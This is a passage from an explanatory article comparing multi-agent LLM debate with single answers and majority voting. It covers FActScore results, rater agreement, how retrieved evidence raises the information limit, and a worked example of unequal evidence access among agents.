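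The choice of measure also affects the ranking. On FActScore, an existing measure of whether individual claims are factually correct, debate scored 0.59 and the single answer 0.32, the reverse of Shin's result. Shin attributes this to debate producing fluent, accurate statements that don't come from the supplied source. Human ratings did not settle which score was better, because the eleven raters agreed hardly more than chance would produce on how faithful explanations were to the evidence. Shin therefore dropped a planned comparison between their ratings and the support score.

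### Giving voters the same evidence

When copies of one model receive retrieved passages or tool output, R, their limit becomes I(θ,R;Y|X). This can be much higher than the limit set by the weights alone, for instance when R describes an event that happened after training. The same limit applies to voting if the voters also receive R.

In Shin's experiment, debate with retrieval was right 49.4% of the time and a single answer with retrieval 48.1%, a difference of four claims out of 300, but debate cost about twelve times as much. Retrieval did not help here, since both scored below a single answer without it. Shin left out self-consistency because the theorem does not cover independent samples, so the results don't show how well a vote would have done with the same passages.

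Unequal access to outside evidence can make debate look better than it is. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and one runs a program that reveals the correct answer. The other two are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority vote is wrong only when both of them are wrong, so it is right 84% of the time. In a debate, the informed agent could show the others the program's output, and all three would be right if they accepted it. Giving all three the output before they vote would have the same effect without a debate.

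The timing of evidence also matters. Evidence supplied at the start can influence every agent's first answer, but if it reaches only one agent late in a debate, it has to overcome the kind of agreement Shu found among code judges.
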